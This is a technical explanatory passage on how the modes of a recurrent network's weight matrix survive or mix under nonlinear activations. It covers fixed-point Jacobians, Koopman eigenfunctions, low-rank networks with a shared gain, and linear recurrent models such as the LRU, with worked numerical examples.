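The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1.058 and 0.142, with eigenvectors (1, -0.117) and (1, 1.717). The growing direction now lies almost along the axis of unit 1, and the two eigenvectors meet at an angle of 66° instead of 90°. In sum and difference coordinates, the Jacobian is [[0.3, 0.6], [0.2, 0.9]]. The difference mode contributes twice as much to the next sum mode as the sum mode does, so W's blocks don't separate the two modes here, even to first order.

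The biased network has two more fixed points, both stable, and each has its own modes.

| Bias | Fixed point | Slopes | Smaller eigenvalue of J, with eigenvector | Larger eigenvalue of J, with eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0.5, (1, 1) | 1.5, (1, -1) |
| None | ±(0.859, -0.859) | 0.263, 0.263 | 0.131, (1, 1) | 0.394, (1, -1) |
| (0.447, 0.549) | (0, 0.894) | 1, 0.2 | 0.142, (1, 1.717) | 1.058, (1, -0.117) |
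| (0.447, 0.549) | (0.488, 0.804) | 0.762, 0.354 | 0.228, (1, 1.402) | 0.888, (1, -0.331) |
| (0.447, 0.549) | (-0.368, 0.931) | 0.864, 0.134 | 0.096, (1, 1.778) | 0.902, (1, -0.087) |

The local blocks are therefore those of D*W, and they can differ between fixed points of the same network. They match W's blocks if D* maps each block's subspace into itself. This holds when all slopes are equal. It also holds when the units mixed by each hidden block have equal slopes, even if slopes differ between groups of units that no block mixes together.

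Unequal slopes can even change the number of blocks. The matrix [[1.5, -0.5], [0.5, 0.2]] has two real eigenvalues, 1.27 and 0.43, so it has two separate modes. At a fixed point with slopes 0.2 and 1, the Jacobian is [[0.3, -0.1], [0.5, 0.2]], whose eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.25 ± 0.22i. The two modes have merged into one 2×2 block that rotates the state within its plane. This cannot happen in the running example, because its W is symmetric. With positive slopes, D*W then has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix √D* W √D*, which are real.

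### The size of the neglected terms

Let Δ be the change in a unit's input caused by the deviation from the fixed point, and let h* be the unit's value at the fixed point. For tanh, the second-order term in the unit's next value is the first-order term multiplied by -h*Δ. When h* = 0, this term vanishes and the leading relative error of the linear approximation is Δ²/3. The error reaches 1% at an input change of about 0.17 when h* = 0, but at only about 0.012 when h* = 0.859.

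The coupling between modes also becomes stronger away from the origin. If the sum mode is small, the exact formula given earlier for the two-unit network reduces to

z₁(t+1) ≈ z₁(t) / (1 + cosh(3z₂(t))).

The factor is 0.5 at the origin and 0.131 at the outer fixed points, which matches the eigenvalues of J. Moving the difference mode by 0.1 in either direction from the origin changes the factor only to 0.489. Starting from (0.859, -0.859), increasing the difference mode by 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.101, 23% below its value at the fixed point, and decreasing it by 0.1 raises the factor to 0.169, 29% above. The coupling is third-order at the origin but second-order at this fixed point, although the two Jacobians have the same eigenvectors.

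### Finding fixed points and slow points

In a network with hundreds of units, one has to find the fixed points numerically. Running the network rarely leads to unstable ones. In the two-unit example, almost every starting state ends at an outer fixed point, and only states with h₁ = h₂ lead to the saddle between them.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method that finds saddles too. They define a function q that is half the squared speed of the state and search for its minima. For discrete time, a survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), gives it as

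q(h) = ½‖F(h) - h‖²,

where F is the whole update at a constant input. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak run the trained network on its task, take states from these runs as starting points and minimise q from each of them. They then compute the Jacobian at every point found and read the local modes from its eigenvectors.

Their networks run in continuous time, and the state holds the units' inputs rather than their outputs. In the notation used here, the Jacobian is -I + WD, so the slopes multiply the columns of W rather than its rows. Both conventions give the same modes, because WD and DW have the same eigenvalues, and W maps each eigenvector of DW with a nonzero eigenvalue to the corresponding eigenvector of WD.

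One of Sussillo and Barak's examples is a network of 1,000 units that has to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse can set to +1 or -1. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and stored the eight possible memories, 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To test whether the network uses the 16 saddles, they gradually increased the strength of one pulse. The state came closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the other memory. The important local mode is therefore the unstable one at the saddle, which determines which of the two memories the network settles into, and it can't be found from W without the slopes of the activation function.

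In another example, a constant input set which of 51 frequencies a network of 200 units produced. Each input had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions that formed a rotating 2×2 block. The frequency of that block closely matched the target in all 51 cases. This is good evidence that a local block can explain behavior some distance from its fixed point, but weaker evidence that the linear description is accurate, because Sussillo and Barak found only that the second-order term was at most half the size of the first-order term on all 51 trajectories.

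Sussillo and Barak also linearise at *slow points*, where the state moves only a little at each step. There, δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t) + c, where c is a small constant drift. They trained a network of 100 units to output the average of its last two input pulses, and found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that stored the two values. They then replaced the network with linear systems, always using the one for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous one into its new place. The approximation works, but it needs many matrices, and a single change of basis may not make all of them block-diagonal.

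Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *JEDI* (2026) uses a later version of the software to check whether a model fitted to neural activity has the same fixed points as the network that produced the activity. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the method to networks trained to recognise what a user is asking for, and finds both stable points and saddles when the input is set to zero. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 points from each memory period of a task and records the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each. This number measures how well the slowest mode retains information, but it doesn't show which units take part in that mode.

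*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This would make fixed points a better basis for comparison than W. But networks trained on the same task don't always have similar fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares networks that solve a context-dependent integration task in different ways. Only the network with the usual solution had fixed points at which one mode neither grew nor decayed.

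Slow points are more controversial. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that the speed limit defining a slow point is subjective and that linear approximations are not valid there. Published limits vary widely. Sussillo and Barak accept q up to 10⁻⁴ in the averaging task, whereas the intent-detection study requires q below 10⁻⁸. Sussillo and Barak partly address the question of validity, noting that the first-order term can dominate in a ring around a slow point, where the deviation is large enough for that term to outweigh the drift but small enough to keep the second-order term small.

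The eigenvalues at a slow point nevertheless mean less than those at a fixed point. Any smooth change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point. Near a point that moves, however slowly, there are curved coordinates in which a continuous-time system flows along parallel straight lines. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017) uses these coordinates to construct functions that grow or decay at any chosen rate near such a point. Local modes at slow points are thus useful approximations for a limited time, but the system does not determine them uniquely.

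### ReLU networks

For ReLU, the slopes stay constant as long as the same units remain active, so the linear description given by J is exact even for large deviations from a fixed point.

The two-unit ReLU network from the earlier example has the matrix W = [[0.5, -0.25], [-0.25, 0.5]], with eigenvalues 0.25 for the sum mode and 0.75 for the difference mode, and a bias of 1 for both units. Its modes are uncoupled near the fixed point (4/3, 4/3), where each unit receives an input of 4/3. Away from the fixed point, the modes contribute 0.25 times the deviation in the sum mode and 0.75 times the deviation in the difference mode to the unit inputs. If the magnitudes of these contributions add up to less than 4/3, neither unit can switch off. Both contributions then keep shrinking, so the modes remain exactly independent.

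With ReLU, one can also find fixed points without minimising q. For each set of active units, the fixed-point equation is linear, so one can solve it and check that the solution activates exactly those units. In this example, assuming that only unit 1 is active gives the state (2, 0). Unit 2 would then receive an input of 0.5 and be active, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that only unit 2 is active, or that neither is, also leads to a contradiction. In *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) call solutions that contradict their assumptions virtual fixed points, and expect most solutions to be virtual. With P ReLU units, there are 2ᴾ sets to check. The search algorithm SCYFI avoids checking all of them by starting each new attempt from the virtual point it has just found.

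Brändle and colleagues use the eigenvectors of each region's matrix to solve their continuous-time networks exactly within that region. Each solution holds only until a unit's value crosses zero, so their program computes the time of the next crossing and then switches to the eigenvectors of the new region.

The Jacobian may not exist at a boundary between regions. The running example, a two-unit ReLU network without bias, has a fixed point at the origin, where both units' inputs are zero. A small deviation (0.1, -0.1) becomes (0.15, 0), and the opposite deviation (-0.1, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.15). A linear map would send opposite deviations to opposite results, so no matrix describes the network near the origin. The other fixed points have local modes, which lie along (1, 0) and (1, 2) at the points (a, 0) with positive a, and along (0, 1) and (2, 1) at the points (0, a). None of these is the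 sum or difference mode of W.

### Curved coordinates near a fixed point

In a tanh network with invertible W, W's hidden blocks survive only in linear approximations if the change of basis must be linear and work for all states. If the new coordinates may be curved, blocks can also survive in the nonlinear dynamics.

The Hartman-Grobman theorem concerns *hyperbolic* fixed points, at which no eigenvalue of J has magnitude exactly 1. In continuous time, the condition is that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. *fSRD* (2026) states the theorem's conclusion as a local equivalence: near the fixed point, a continuous and continuously invertible map H turns the nonlinear system into its linearisation. In discrete time, where the theorem also needs J to be invertible, this means

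H(F(h)) = J H(h).

This equation has no error term, so if P⁻¹JP is block-diagonal, the components of P⁻¹H(h) split into exactly independent parts. The blocks of J, unlike those of W, are exact near every such fixed point.

Continuity alone is a weak requirement, however. The matrix [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] served earlier as an example of an influence that no change of basis can remove. Call its coordinates x and y, so that x becomes 0.5x + y while y becomes 0.5y. The combination

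X = x + 2y log₂|y|, with X = x at y = 0,

then becomes exactly 0.5X, and the influence is gone. The new coordinates are continuous and invertible, but they have an infinite slope at y = 0. Continuous coordinates can also change the rates. If x halves at every step, x³ shrinks to an eighth. A split that exists only in continuous coordinates thus shows little about the original modes.

Smooth coordinates are more informative, because they preserve the eigenvalues of J and the sizes of its blocks. Sternberg's theorem provides them under a *non-resonance* condition. For discrete-time networks, the condition is that no eigenvalue equals a product of two or more eigenvalues, with repetitions allowed (Kvalheim and Revzen, 2019, *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions for stable fixed points*).

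A small example shows where the condition comes from. Suppose that x becomes 0.5x and y becomes μy + x². The term x² couples y to x, and the obvious way to remove it is to use Y = y + cx² in place of y. For Y to become exactly μY, c must satisfy 1 + 0.25c = μc, so

c = 1/(μ - 0.25).

With μ = 0.3, c is 20 and the modes separate. With μ = 0.26, c is 100 and the coordinate is strongly curved. At μ = 0.25, the eigenvalue μ equals 0.5 × 0.5, and no value of c separates the modes. The other coordinate changes that would separate them involve a logarithm and are not twice differentiable.

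The two-unit tanh network meets the condition at all three of its unbiased fixed points. At the outer two, the eigenvalues are 0.131 and 0.394. The largest products of two or more eigenvalues, allowing repeats, are 0.155 and 0.061, so no product equals an eigenvalue. At the origin, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, and a resonance would require a positive power of 3 to equal a power of 2, which is impossible. Each fixed point therefore has smooth coordinates around it in which the modes are exactly independent.

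### Koopman eigenfunctions

These coordinates can reach far beyond the neighbourhood of a stable fixed point. A convenient way to describe them is the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. It replaces a function g(h) by g(F(h)), the value that g will have one step later. This operation is linear in g even if F is nonlinear. An *eigenfunction* ψ satisfies

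ψ(F(h)) = λψ(h),

so its value changes by the same factor at every step, just like a mode of a linear network. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator* shows that near the fixed point such a function is approximately a weighted sum of the unit deviations, with weights from a left eigenvector of the Jacobian. Even the exact coordinates therefore start out along the modes of D*W and not along those of W.

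The set of all states that eventually approach a stable fixed point is its *basin of attraction*. To extend an eigenfunction from a small neighbourhood to the whole basin, one runs the network for t steps until it arrives in the neighbourhood and then divides by the factor it has picked up:

ψ(h) = ψ(Fᵗ(h)) / λᵗ.

For flows, Lan and Mezić (2013) used the system's own motion in this way to extend the Hartman-Grobman theorem to a whole basin. Kvalheim and Revzen prove that, under Sternberg's conditions, the smooth coordinates on the basin are uniquely determined by their first derivatives at the fixed point. For the slowest mode, which matters most for memory, much milder conditions are enough. Kvalheim, Hong and Revzen (2020) show in *Generic Properties of Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points and Periodic Orbits* that their classification of all smooth eigenfunctions covers "typical"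 smooth flows.

The formal results of Kvalheim and Revzen assume that the update can be run backwards from every state in the basin. A tanh update can't be, because it never produces values outside the range from -1 to 1. But the extension above uses only forward steps, and when W is invertible, two different states never have the same successor, so the coordinates still distinguish all states in the basin.

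In the two-unit network, the basin of (0.859, -0.859) consists of all states with h₁ > h₂. In this basin, the sum mode has an exact counterpart, ψ₁(h), which is the limit of z₁(t)/0.131ᵗ for a run that starts at h. Such a limit may not exist for modes other than the slowest, but here the network's symmetry rules out the terms that could prevent it. From the state (0.8, 0), the two quantities change as follows.

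| Step | Sum mode z₁ | Factor from the previous step | Coordinate ψ₁ | Factor from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | | 6.24 | |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.355 | 0.820 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.0406 | 0.286 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.00881 | 0.217 | 0.0142 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.00151 | 0.172 | 0.00186 | 0.131 |

The difference mode affects the sum mode's rate of decay at every step, but ψ₁ shrinks by its own constant factor from the first step. This block is exact even far from the fixed point, although the network is nonlinear.

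### Conditions and costs

Exact blocks of this kind have several restrictions, one being that each holds only within a single basin. A linear map has either one fixed point or infinitely many, so no invertible coordinates can make a network with three fixed points linear everywhere. *fSRD* makes the same point for systems with several attractors, and *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) adds that no single Koopman expansion converges uniformly across them. In the example, ψ₁ grows without limit as the state approaches the line h₁ = h₂, where the basin ends. A network that stores eight memories in eight stable fixed points needs at least eight sets of coordinates.

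The theorems require hyperbolicity, which excludes some interesting networks. If a network stores a continuous quantity along a line of fixed points, one eigenvalue at each of them equals 1, so the theorems do not apply. The same is true of the fixed points (a, 0) and (0, a) of the two-unit ReLU network. *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows* (2025) weakens the conditions and covers continuous-time systems that need only be defined forwards in time, but the coordinates it gives are only continuous, so they have the weaknesses described above.

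ReLU creates another difficulty because it discards information. In the biased ReLU network above, the states (0, 8) and (1, 8.5) both move to (0, 5). Any eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue has the same value at both states, so these eigenfunctions cannot form a complete set of coordinates for the basin.

The input must also stay constant, and this restriction matters most for networks that process sequences. An input pulse has the same effect on a mode of a linear network at any time, but in curved coordinates the effect depends on the state. Although the modes are independent while the input is constant, the effect of a pulse on one mode depends on the other. In the two-unit network, when the sum mode is small, the same small change in it changes ψ₁ about 14 times as much when the difference mode is 0.4 as it does at the fixed point.

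Readouts become more complicated for a similar reason. In linear coordinates, the output is a weighted sum of the modes. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator* shows that in the nonlinear case, recovering the original state generally takes an infinite series of products of eigenfunctions, such as ψ₁ψ₂ and ψ₁²ψ₂. *Learning Global Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes linearisation by a nonlinear change of coordinates, which keeps the number of variables the same, from linearisation through the Koopman operator, which usually needs infinitely many variables.

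The existence of coordinates that separate the modes also reveals little about how a network is organised. A smooth network with a stable fixed point has them whenever there are no exact coincidences among the eigenvalues, even if its weights have no structure. The same problem arose earlier with unrestricted coordinates. The eigenvalues and the shape of ψ₁ are still informative.

### Following one block along a curve

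Marraffa and colleagues aim for less than full independence. They start from the eigenvectors of one slow block at a fixed point and follow the *spectral submanifold*, the smoothest curved surface that is tangent to these eigenvectors and that the dynamics never leave. Motion on the surface can be nonlinear, so the surface can pass through several fixed points or contain a repeating cycle, which a linearised block cannot do.

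Marraffa and colleagues applied this to three trained networks. For a 100-unit network that makes decisions depending on context, a polynomial equation in one variable reproduced the choices, with a mean trajectory error of about 0.03. One unstable fixed point lies on the curve between two stable ones, and the input moves the unstable point, which changes how many starting states lead to each choice. For a 100-unit sine-wave generator, the surface was two-dimensional and contained a stable cycle with a frequency of 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network. The trajectory error was much larger, about 0.5, so the model matches the rhythm better than the exact state. In a 256-unit memory network, earlier researchers had described a ring of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues found a closed curve with only two fixed points, one unstable and one stable. The state drifts slowly along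 the curve from the unstable point to the stable one.

The two-unit tanh network also has such a curve. Without a bias, it is the straight line h₁ = -h₂, on which the difference mode follows z₂(t+1) = tanh(1.5z₂(t)). This equation has all three fixed points, the saddle and the two stable ones. With the bias (0.447, 0.549), the curve bends. It passes through the fixed points (-0.368, 0.931), (0, 0.894) and (0.488, 0.804) with slopes of -0.087, -0.117 and -0.331. These are the directions of the eigenvectors for the larger eigenvalue in the table of fixed points, so the local modes that differed between fixed points are tangents to a single curve.

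Such a curve is a nonlinear counterpart of an invariant subspace but not of a decoupled block, because the rate at which other states approach it depends on their position along it. Without a bias, each step multiplies the distance from the line h₁ = -h₂ by 0.5 near the saddle and by 0.131 near the stable points.

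## Averaging over many units in low-rank networks

In a small tanh network, the modes mix because each unit applies φ to its own combination of them. In some large networks most of this mixing averages out, and hidden blocks then remain visible at every state, not only near fixed points. The best-understood examples are *low-rank* networks, whose recurrent matrix is a sum of a few outer products:

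W = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ, with r running from 1 to R.

Here N is the number of units, R is much smaller than N, and each vector m⁽ʳ⁾ or n⁽ʳ⁾ has one entry per unit. With 1,000 units and R = 2, the matrix has a million weights, but 4,000 numbers determine all of them.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied matrices of this kind with a random matrix added. They noted that several older methods of building networks already produce low-rank terms. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, has one outer product for each stored item, and feeding a readout back into a network also adds one. In their theory, the random matrix adds noise to the units' inputs, which weakens the structured activity and, if the matrix is strong enough, makes the activity chaotic. The derivation below leaves out the random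 matrix.

### The latent equation

Work on low-rank networks mostly uses continuous time and lets the state x hold the units' inputs, so that dx/dt = -x + Wφ(x). The recurrent term is always a combination of the vectors m⁽ʳ⁾. Without external input, every other component of x therefore decays, which leaves

xᵢ = Σᵣ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾κᵣ.

The R numbers κᵣ are the *latent variables*. Substituting this into the equation for x gives

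dκᵣ/dt = -κᵣ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ φ(Σₛ mᵢ⁽ˢ⁾κₛ).

This is exact for any N, and it still contains a sum over all units. Now suppose that each unit's 2R entries come from one joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, independently of the other units. As N grows, the average over units approaches the expected value E[nφ(y)], where y is the input to a random unit and is itself Gaussian. Stein's lemma then separates the weights from the activation:

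E[nφ(y)] = E[ny] E[φ′(y)].

We can prove that E[nφ(y)] = E[ny]E[φ′(y)] by writing n as a multiple of y plus a remainder that is independent of y. The remainder has mean zero and contributes nothing, so E[nφ(y)] equals E[yφ(y)] times E[ny]/E[y²]. Integration by parts gives E[yφ(y)] = E[y²]E[φ′(y)], and E[y²] cancels.

Let S be the R×R matrix of overlaps, with entries Sᵣₛ = E[n⁽ʳ⁾m⁽ˢ⁾]. The first factor is then entry r of Sκ, and the second is the same for every r. Calling it g gives

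dκ/dt = -κ + g(κ)Sκ.

The gain g is one number, the average slope of φ over all units. A change of latent basis can always make the vectors m⁽ʳ⁾ uncorrelated with variance 1. The variance of y is then ‖κ‖², so g depends only on the length of κ. The same steps applied to the standard form give κ(t+1) = g(κ(t))Sκ(t).

### Blocks with a shared gain

As Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, point out, the non-zero eigenvalues of W are those of the overlap matrix. The hidden blocks of W are therefore the blocks of S, apart from directions that W maps to zero. With new latent coordinates κ = Qz, the equation becomes

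dz/dt = -z + g Q⁻¹SQ z.

Since g is a single number, it commutes with every invertible Q, including rotations. If Q⁻¹SQ is block-diagonal, the blocks affect each other only through g. The equation has the same form as the one for the length-based activations described earlier, although every unit here applies its own φ.

A shared gain is a limited kind of coupling. In the standard form, κ(t) equals Sᵗκ(0) multiplied by all the gains up to time t, so κ differs from its value in the linear network only in length. In continuous time, κ passes through the same directions as in the linear network but at a different speed.

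The two-unit example can be repeated with latent variables by setting S = [[1, -0.5], [-0.5, 1]]. For φ, take erf(√π x/2), an S-shaped function similar to tanh, for which the gain has the simple formula

g = 1/√(1 + (π/2)‖κ‖²).

The states (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0) again have equal sum modes. Their gains are 0.816 and 0.706, and their next sum modes are 0.163 and 0.141, so the difference mode still affects the sum mode. But the second state's next difference mode is 0.424, exactly 3 times its next sum mode, as in the linear network. In the two-unit tanh network, the ratio was about 3.7.

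With ReLU, half of the units have a positive input on average at any non-zero κ, so g is always 1/2. The latent equation is then linear and its blocks are independent, whereas in the two-unit ReLU network the difference mode could double the sum mode at the next step. Adding a common bias restores the coupling, because the share of active units then depends on ‖κ‖.

### Competition between two modes

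With a saturating φ, the shared gain can change the long-term behavior. Suppose S is [[2, -0.5], [-0.5, 2]], which has eigenvalue 1.5 for the sum mode and 2.5 for the difference mode. On its own, each mode holds a steady value when g times its eigenvalue equals 1, which happens at ±0.631 for the sum mode and ±1.293 for the difference mode. Now suppose the sum mode starts at its own steady value and the difference mode starts at 0.05.

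| Step | Sum mode | Difference mode | Gain g | Factor for the sum mode, 1.5g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.631 | 0.050 | 0.666 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.138 | 0.660 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.604 | 0.370 | 0.623 | 0.934 |
| 6 | 0.486 | 0.825 | 0.508 | 0.762 |
| 8 | 0.251 | 1.186 | 0.422 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 1.277 | 0.403 | 0.605 |

As the difference mode grows, it pushes more units into the flat parts of φ, which lowers the gain g for both modes. The sum mode would have stayed at 0.631 without the difference mode, but instead it decays to zero. The two modes cannot both persist, because g would have to equal both 1/1.5 and 1/2.5.

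Two blocks with a shared gain have only two stable states, whereas two independent units that can each settle at a positive or a negative value have four. Beiran and colleagues show that, when the eigenvalues of S are real and distinct, a network of this type has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. Pairs of complex eigenvalues can produce oscillations, and the gain changes their frequency. In continuous time, a block [[σ, -ω], [ω, σ]] with σ above 1 settles into a cycle of frequency ω/σ instead of ω, because the gain g settles at 1/σ.

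Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, tested this competition in simulations. They built a network from two rank-two parts, one producing an oscillation and the other producing two stable states, so that the overlap matrix had two separate blocks. At first, both pairs of latent variables moved much as they would have alone. Once the oscillation had grown, the other pair decayed to zero and its two stable states disappeared. Making the second part stronger than the first reversed the outcome. This interference remains as N goes to infinity, so it doesn't come from accidental overlaps between the parts.

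Marschall and colleagues also tried to switch tasks with an input aligned with the desired task's subspace. This failed because the input changed the gain equally for both tasks. Strengthening one task's part of W worked, often with only a small change. The *eLife* reviewers called the evidence solid but asked whether inputs could switch tasks after all.

### Why the unit axes no longer matter

The R entries of unit i in the vectors m⁽ʳ⁾ form a vector mᵢ. The unit's input is the dot product mᵢ·κ, so φ acts along the direction of mᵢ in latent space. The two-unit network has only two such directions, (1, 1) and (1, -1) in mode coordinates, and rotating the state changes its angles to them. In a large network with Gaussian weights, the vectors mᵢ point in every direction. Each unit still applies an elementwise φ, but no direction is special in the average over units.

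The argument becomes exact when the vectors m⁽ʳ⁾ are uncorrelated with variance 1. The corresponding entries nᵢ then equal Smᵢ plus noise that is independent of mᵢ. The noise averages out, and the recurrent term becomes S times the average of mᵢφ(mᵢ·κ). Rotating or reflecting all the mᵢ does not change their distribution, so rotating or reflecting κ does the same to the average. As shown earlier, a function with this property equals κ times a scalar that depends only on the length of κ. This step requires only that the distribution be the same in every direction, while the scalar equals the average slope because the distribution is Gaussian.

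These results are consistent with the earlier proof that an exact split of a tanh network with an invertible W needs coordinate blocks. A low-rank W is singular, the blocks still share a gain, and the latent equation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units.

### Networks of finite size

In a finite network of N units, the average over units differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√N. For two independent vectors with entries of variance 1, the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.088 with 128 units and 0.032 with 1,000. In the example of two competing modes, a chance overlap of 0.032 that couples the sum and difference modes in both directions would tilt them by about 2°, because their eigenvalues differ by 1. If the eigenvalues were nearly equal, the same overlap could tilt the modes much further.

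Beiran and colleagues describe an extreme case in which S is a multiple of the identity. For R = 2 and infinitely many units, the theory predicts a ring of stable states. In simulations with 1,000 units, the state moved quickly to the ring but then drifted slowly along it, usually towards one of two stable fixed points.

Such errors do not average out over time, because the weights are fixed. Castellanos, Coolen and Viana distinguish these "frozen" corrections from random fluctuations in time in *Finite Size Effects in Separable Recurrent Neural Networks*. For networks with noise, *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) finds that the latent variables fluctuate around a fixed point by an amount of order 1/√N, but it also describes a case in which the effect on the output does not shrink as the network grows.

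Small overlaps also matter when there are many blocks. Marschall and colleagues increased the number of tasks in proportion to the number of units. Beyond a certain ratio, the combined overlaps produced irregular activity, which the researchers identified as chaos, though reviewers questioned this. In this state no single task controls the gain, and its average over so many tasks is nearly constant, so each block behaves like a separate linear system driven by noise. The blocks are closer to independent than in the two-task network, but they can no longer produce stable cycles or store several states.

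### Populations with separate gains

So far all units have come from a single distribution. Beiran and colleagues let units belong to several populations, each with its own Gaussian distribution. With zero means and no external input, Stein's lemma applies to each population separately and gives

dκ/dt = -κ + Σₚ αₚ gₚ(κ) Sₚκ,

where αₚ is the fraction of units in population p, gₚ is their average slope and Sₚ is their overlap matrix. The gains differ if the entries of m vary more in one population than in another, because the population with the larger entries saturates first.

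The overlap matrix of the whole network, Σₚ αₚSₚ, determines the non-zero eigenvalues of W, but it describes the dynamics only near zero. For example, suppose two equal populations have S₁ = [[2, -0.5], [-0.5, 2]] and S₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. When both gains are 1, the fastest-growing mode lies 22.5° from the κ₁ axis. It moves to 45° if the second population saturates, and onto the axis if the first does. No fixed change of basis separates the modes in all three states. When the gains can vary independently, the dynamics keep a block structure only if every Sₚ has that structure in the same basis.

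Even shared blocks usually interact through the gains. They become fully independent if each has its own population, so that m⁽¹⁾ and n⁽¹⁾ are zero outside population 1, and m⁽²⁾ and n⁽²⁾ are zero outside population 2. Each latent variable then has its own gain, and both can hold steady values at the same time. But no weight connects the two populations, so the blocks are coordinate blocks of W.

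Multiple populations also allow behavior that we wouldn't expect from the eigenvalues of W, even with one latent variable. Beiran and colleagues describe a network in which a population with a negative overlap dominates at small κ but saturates early, so a population with a positive overlap dominates at larger κ. For example, suppose the first half of the units have overlap -4 and an m-variance of 25, and the second half have overlap 5 and an m-variance of 0.2. The only non-zero eigenvalue of W is then 0.5, so the linear network always decays to zero. With the S-shaped φ used above, the network has stable states at 0 and at about ±3.7, and κ moves to one of the outer states if it starts more than about 0.14 from zero. Given enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system over a limited range of κ. We therefore can't infer much from low rank alone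 about whether the latent variables separate.

### Tasks that need several populations

Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, asked which tasks need more than one population. For each task, they trained low-rank networks and found the smallest rank that worked. They then fitted one or more Gaussian populations to the trained weights and drew new networks from the fit. If the new networks still performed the task, the fitted populations had captured enough of the weights' structure for that task.

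| Task | Smallest rank | Fewest populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the direction of motion | 1 | 1 |
| Combining evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing two stimuli separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Judging one of two signals, depending on context | 1 | 2 |
| The same with n contexts | 1 | n |
| Deciding whether two stimuli match | 2 | 2 |
| Deciding whether two stimuli differ | 2 | 2 |

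In the context task, the network receives motion and color signals, and a cue indicates which one to accumulate in its single latent variable, κ. In one population with zero means, both signals reach κ multiplied by the same gain g, so the cue can weaken them only together. With two populations, the cue can saturate the one that carries the irrelevant signal and leave the other responsive. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* also found a rank-one matrix sufficient for its task and describes the number of populations as limiting what the latent variable can compute.

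The table does not rule out solutions with fewer populations. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had already built a rank-two, single-population network for context-dependent integration. In later experiments by Dubreuil's group, however, single-population networks drawn from trained ones did not reach good accuracy on the context task, even at higher rank and after further training.

Trained networks may also need more than a low-rank matrix. In the networks that *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* studied, a low-rank core produced the main dynamics, but accurate localisation and robustness to unfamiliar inputs depended on additional modes of W. A latent equation for the core alone would omit those modes.

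## Linear recurrent models

In the networks described so far, modes interact because the activation function acts between one state and the next. Many recent sequence models avoid this by leaving the activation out of the recurrence. In these *linear recurrent models*, the state update is linear in the state, and nonlinear layers act only on the inputs before the recurrence or on the outputs after it. Researchers also call them state-space models, a name from control theory. Their hidden blocks are exact, but so common that finding them is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

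### A nonlinear layer after the recurrence

The derivation for the linear network used a linear readout, but it also holds for a nonlinear readout that begins with a weight matrix. Suppose the linear two-unit network has the output tanh(2h₁ + h₂). Since h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ - z₂, the same output is tanh(3z₁ + z₂). The input to tanh is the same in both cases, so P does not need to commute with tanh.

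*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) proves this for every readout. A readout f(h) becomes f(Pz), and the outputs agree at every step. If f is a multilayer network, P merges into its first weight matrix.

Without that first matrix, P cannot be merged into the next layer. If ReLU acts directly on the units after the recurrence, then h₁ = z₁ + z₂ gives ReLU(z₁ + z₂), which can differ from ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). For z = (0.5, -0.5), the first is 0 and the second is 0.5. The recurrence still splits into separate modes, but the next layer has to combine them before it applies the activation.

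The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes advantage of this. It trains the eigenvalues directly instead of training a dense matrix and diagonalising it. Each eigenvalue is a complex number with magnitude r, which sets how slowly the mode decays, and angle θ, which sets how fast it rotates. The parametrisation keeps r below 1. A complex weight matrix then combines the modes, and the real part of the result goes into a multilayer network. Elelimy and colleagues explain that the LRU has to discard the imaginary part because training does not force the weights into a form that makes the imaginary parts cancel, as the correct weight matrix would if the modes came from a real dense network.

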